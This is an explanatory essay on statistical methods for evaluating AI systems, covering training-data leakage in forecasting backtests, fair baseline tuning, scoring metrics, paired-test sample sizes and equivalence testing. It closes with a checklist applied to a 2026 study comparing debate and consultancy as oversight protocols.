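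A model's stated training cutoff is also an unreliable guide to what its training data includes. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with an October 2023 cutoff about a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi. Once the prompt said that its cutoff was November, the model gave the meeting's correct November date. It may have guessed, since newspapers had already discussed the visit. Even so, the model's release date is a safer limit than its stated cutoff.

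Researchers often check for leaked answers by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, show that this check can wrongly indicate leakage in a model that has seen no answers. They tested five models only on questions settled at least 30 days after each model's cutoff. Relative to a human crowd, four models did significantly better on the older questions, which would count as a sign of leakage under the usual check. Models probably did better on these questions because they know more about the period close to their cutoff.

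One suggested test for memorisation is to look for a sudden jump in error at the cutoff, because memorised answers stop there while ordinary knowledge fades gradually. Another is to compare the model with a similar one that cannot have seen the answers.

Even a partial leak can distort a score. If leaked information moves a forecast a fraction *w* of the way to the outcome, the remaining error is (1 − *w*) times the original, so the Brier score falls by a share of

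1 − (1 − *w*)².

Suppose an honest forecast is 60% and the event happens, for a score of 0.16. A leak that moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 80%, cuts the score to 0.04. Moving halfway therefore produces 75% of the improvement that knowing the answer would.

### Equal tuning and the best of twenty methods

Researchers usually spend longer on their own method than on the baseline. Zhang and colleagues looked at how the original papers tested five forms of multi-agent discussion. Two of the papers never compared their method with a single model told to think step by step, and a third did so only on a dataset it introduced.

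Trying many versions of a method on the test questions and reporting the best one inflates the score through luck. Suppose a team tries twenty ways of combining judges' answers on 128 questions, and none is truly better than a majority vote. If each method and the vote differ in correctness on 15% of the questions, the gap between their scores has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points. The best of the twenty will appear to beat the vote by about 6 points, and there is a 40% chance that at least one will appear significantly better. Both figures are lower if the twenty methods resemble one another.

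The remedy is to choose on one set of questions and score on another:

1. Set aside the test questions.
2. Try all versions of the new method on the remaining questions and keep the best.
3. Give the baseline the same number of tries on the same questions.
4. Score both winners once on the test questions.

Without the third step, selection luck doesn't affect the final scores, but the new method still benefits from extra tuning. Picking the strongest baseline by its test score is the opposite mistake. It makes the baseline too hard to beat, just as picking the best individual in hindsight does.

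*The Cost of Language* (2026) tests an adjustable change to models that process both images and text, and shows how much the results can depend on how the strength of that change is chosen. The researchers warn that their significance tests don't correct for choosing the strength separately for each task. When they used one strength throughout, the result for the main model was significant across six tasks combined (*p* = 0.025), but not on any single task after correcting for multiple tests. In other models, the clear effects were two gains and three losses.

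Forecasting contests have another source of luck, because one event can decide many questions. Paleka and colleagues describe an AI forecaster that assumes one party will win the US election and bases all its political forecasts on that. If that party has an even chance of winning, the forecaster does very well half the time and very badly the other half, so it is more likely to come first than an honest forecaster. When a contest has many entrants, the winner's score therefore probably overstates its skill. Researchers can reduce this problem by testing over several periods, with forecasts made on different dates.

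### Percentages and points

A fall in the Brier score from 0.23 to 0.15 is an improvement of 0.08, or about 35%. The percentage depends on the baseline, so the same 0.08 would be a 20% improvement on a baseline of 0.40 and 67% on one of 0.12. Percentages are useful for comparing papers that use different Brier scales, but they make a gain over a good baseline look larger than an equal gain over a poor one.

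Part of the score is also unavoidable, because some outcomes, like coin flips, are unpredictable. If the best possible score on these questions were 0.10, the new method would have removed 0.08 of the avoidable 0.13, or 62%. Researchers rarely know the best possible score, so they should report both methods' scores and let readers calculate the percentage reduction themselves.

The same choice arises with accuracy. A rise from 90% to 95% is a gain of 5 percentage points, but it also halves the number of errors. The reduction in errors may be the more useful figure if each error does serious harm.

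The mix of questions also affects the measured gain. Paleka and colleagues consider a test with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about rare events, each with a 5% chance. Someone who always gives these base rates scores 0.149, where lower is better. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but learns nothing about the coin flips scores 0.125. A second forecaster, who improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the coin flips but learns nothing about the rare events, scores 0.099. The second forecaster gets the better average, although the first would be far more useful if the rare events were disasters. Separate scores for common and rare events would show this difference.

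Calibration alone can be even more misleading. If one of 100 cardinals will become pope, giving each a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help predict which one. Suppose another forecaster gives 10% to each of five favorites, including the winner, and about 0.5% to everyone else. That forecast is less well calibrated but more useful, and it has a better Brier score (0.0085 versus 0.0099).

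### When accuracy rewards a judge for agreeing

If most answers are right, a judge can score well by accepting all of them. Suppose three judges each check 100 answers, of which 80 are right:

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 0.44 |
| Checks a little | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 80% | 0.66 |
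| Checks a lot | 62 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 78% | 0.72 |

By accuracy, the judge who catches 16 of the 20 mistakes is the worst of the three. Macro-F1, which gives right and wrong answers equal weight, reverses the order. If the judge makes *E* errors in total, its two parts are

F1 for right answers = 2 × right answers accepted / (2 × right answers accepted + *E*)

F1 for wrong answers = 2 × wrong answers rejected / (2 × wrong answers rejected + *E*).

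Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers. The judge who accepts everything makes 20 errors and scores 160/180 = 0.89 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.44.

Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 for this reason, but it also changes with the mix of right and wrong answers. If half the answers were wrong, the judge who checks a lot would score 0.79 instead of 0.72 without behaving any differently. Separate error rates for right and wrong answers don't depend on the mix, so papers should report them whichever summary score they use.

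### How many questions a comparison needs

When two methods answer the same questions, researchers should use a **paired test**, which analyses the difference on each question instead of treating the scores as unrelated. Only the questions that exactly one method gets right are evidence of which method is better.

Suppose one method is right 83% of the time and another 80%, and exactly one of them is right on 15% of questions. The better method then wins on 9% of questions and loses on 6%. With *d* for the share of questions where exactly one is right and δ for the difference in accuracy, the number of questions needed is about

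7.85 × (*d* − δ²) / δ².

This is equivalent to a formula that Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, uses for language models. The 7.85 gives 80% power at the 5% level, which means an 80% chance of a significant result if the difference is real and a 5% chance if there is none. Here the formula gives

7.85 × (0.15 − 0.0009) / 0.0009 = about 1,300 questions.

If each method had answered a different set of questions, each would need about 2,600.

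Oversight experiments often have far fewer questions. The 2024 debate study by Kenton and colleagues used 128 per task, and Elasky and colleagues used 120 logic puzzles. With so few questions and the same rate of disagreement, a study has only about a one in seven chance of detecting a 3-point difference. The true difference would have to be 9 or 10 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

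When new questions are scarce, researchers can detect smaller differences between models by asking each question several times. In a 198-question example from Miller (2024), *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, taking ten answers to each question from each model instead of one reduces the smallest difference the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. Further repetition helps less and less because it doesn't reduce the chance variation that comes from which questions the researchers chose.

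Repeated answers to one question, questions about the same passage, and judges' verdicts on the same debate are also not independent. Researchers who treat them as independent will overstate their certainty. On one reading test, Miller found that accounting for questions that shared a passage tripled the standard error. The usual solution is to treat each passage, question or debate as a single unit when calculating uncertainty.

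This mistake may be common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. That paper also describes a good way to check the whole procedure, by comparing a model with a second sample of its own answers. If these comparisons often show a significant difference, something is wrong with the test.

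Testing many pairs of methods also takes more questions. Kotawala calculates that a strict correction for 40 comparisons roughly doubles the number needed. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends paired analysis to several models at once, and the software in *evalci* (2026) runs the standard paired tests.

### How to show that two methods are equally good

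A non-significant difference may mean only that the study was too small, yet researchers often treat it as evidence of equality. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical studies, 59 of which claimed equivalence because a test had found no significant difference.

An **equivalence test** checks whether the whole confidence interval lies within a margin set in advance, as with the Metaculus results. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) is a standard introduction. A test at the 5% level uses a 90% interval.

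In one example from *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026), a cheaper scheduling program has to match an expensive one's delays to within 2%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −1.1% to +1.4%, so the program passes even this stricter version of the test. If the upper end had been +2.6%, the study would have shown neither a difference nor equivalence.

A difference can also be statistically significant but too small to matter. *NOLLI* (2026) compares each language model's scores on puzzles in English and Korean, with an equivalence margin of 10 points. Four of the 12 models tested this way did significantly better in one language, but the gaps were at most 4.8 points, so all 12 passed the equivalence test.

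Equivalence takes slightly more questions to establish than a difference of the same size. For two methods that are truly equal, the number needed for a margin of *m* is about

8.56 × *d* / *m*².

With a 3-point margin and 15% disagreement, this requires about 1,430 questions. The 8.56 allows for the interval having to lie within both ends of the margin, as does the formula in NIVEDI's *Sample Size Calculator*, a tool for planning trials. Singh's formula omits this allowance and gives about 1,030 questions, enough for a 60% chance of success instead of the intended 80%.

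About 1,030 questions are enough to show **non-inferiority**, meaning that a method is not worse by more than the margin. Showing this is often sufficient to justify an oversight protocol that uses fewer resources. For example, someone who wants to replace a full debate with a single critique does not need to rule out that the critique is better.

Singh examined 16 published claims that a compressed language model, which needs less memory, performs as well as the original. None used a margin, set in advance, for how far apart the two could be and still count as equal. Singh also found that models with nearly equal accuracy can get different questions right. Two compressed versions of one model differed in accuracy by 0.58 points on 1,000 mathematics problems, but on 17.7% of the problems one was right and the other wrong. Two oversight protocols with equal accuracy might likewise catch different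 mistakes, so using both could catch more than using either alone.

### A checklist for reading a paper

1. Is the baseline the one that the claim needs?
2. Did both sides have the same questions, dates, information, tools, time and scoring?
3. Did both sides get the same amount of tuning, on questions outside the test?
4. Does the paper give both scores as well as the gain?
5. If judges accept or reject answers, does it give separate error rates for right and wrong ones?
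6. Is there a confidence interval for the paired difference, with related answers treated as one unit?
7. Could the study have detected a difference small enough to matter?
8. If the paper claims equality, did the researchers state a margin in advance?
9. Did they release the individual answers, so that others can try a different baseline?

The May 2026 paper by Elasky and colleagues does well on most of these points. Open consultancy is a suitable baseline for its claim that adding a critic helps, and both sides used the same models, solutions and problems. The paper gives both scores and separate error rates, and the researchers released prompts and outputs. But they controlled for the critic's extra computation only on the programming problems, so the gains on the logic puzzles could partly come from the extra computation.

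Tuning is the weakest part of the comparison. The researchers wrote the simpler judge prompt after reading debates from the test problems where the judge had wrongly rejected a solution. Choosing a prompt this way could have favored debate, although the new prompt mainly helped consultancy. Neither the original 14-point gain nor the later 7-point gain comes from prompts tuned equally for both methods on problems separate from the test set.

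Testing on fewer questions gives a less precise estimate of the gain. On 976 programming problems, the 14-point gain with the larger Qwen models has a 95% confidence interval from 10.5 to 17.8 points. On the 120 logic puzzles, the 15.7-point gain with Claude Opus has an interval from 6.2 to 25.8 points, so debate very probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The conclusions from the five main results stay the same after a correction for testing five pairings, but the paper contains about 30 comparisons and does not correct for all of them together.

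For the two pairings where debate and consultancy did not differ significantly, the researchers do not claim that the two are equal. They calculate that the study could reliably have detected gains of about 3 points in one pairing and 5 in the other. The 95% intervals for the difference run from −0.9 to 3.7 points and from −3.4 to 3.1. The researchers set no equivalence margin in advance, but a reader who considers differences under 4 points unimportant can reasonably treat debate and consultancy as equally good for these models. That conclusion isn't justified for a reader who cares about a 3-point difference, because both intervals include one.
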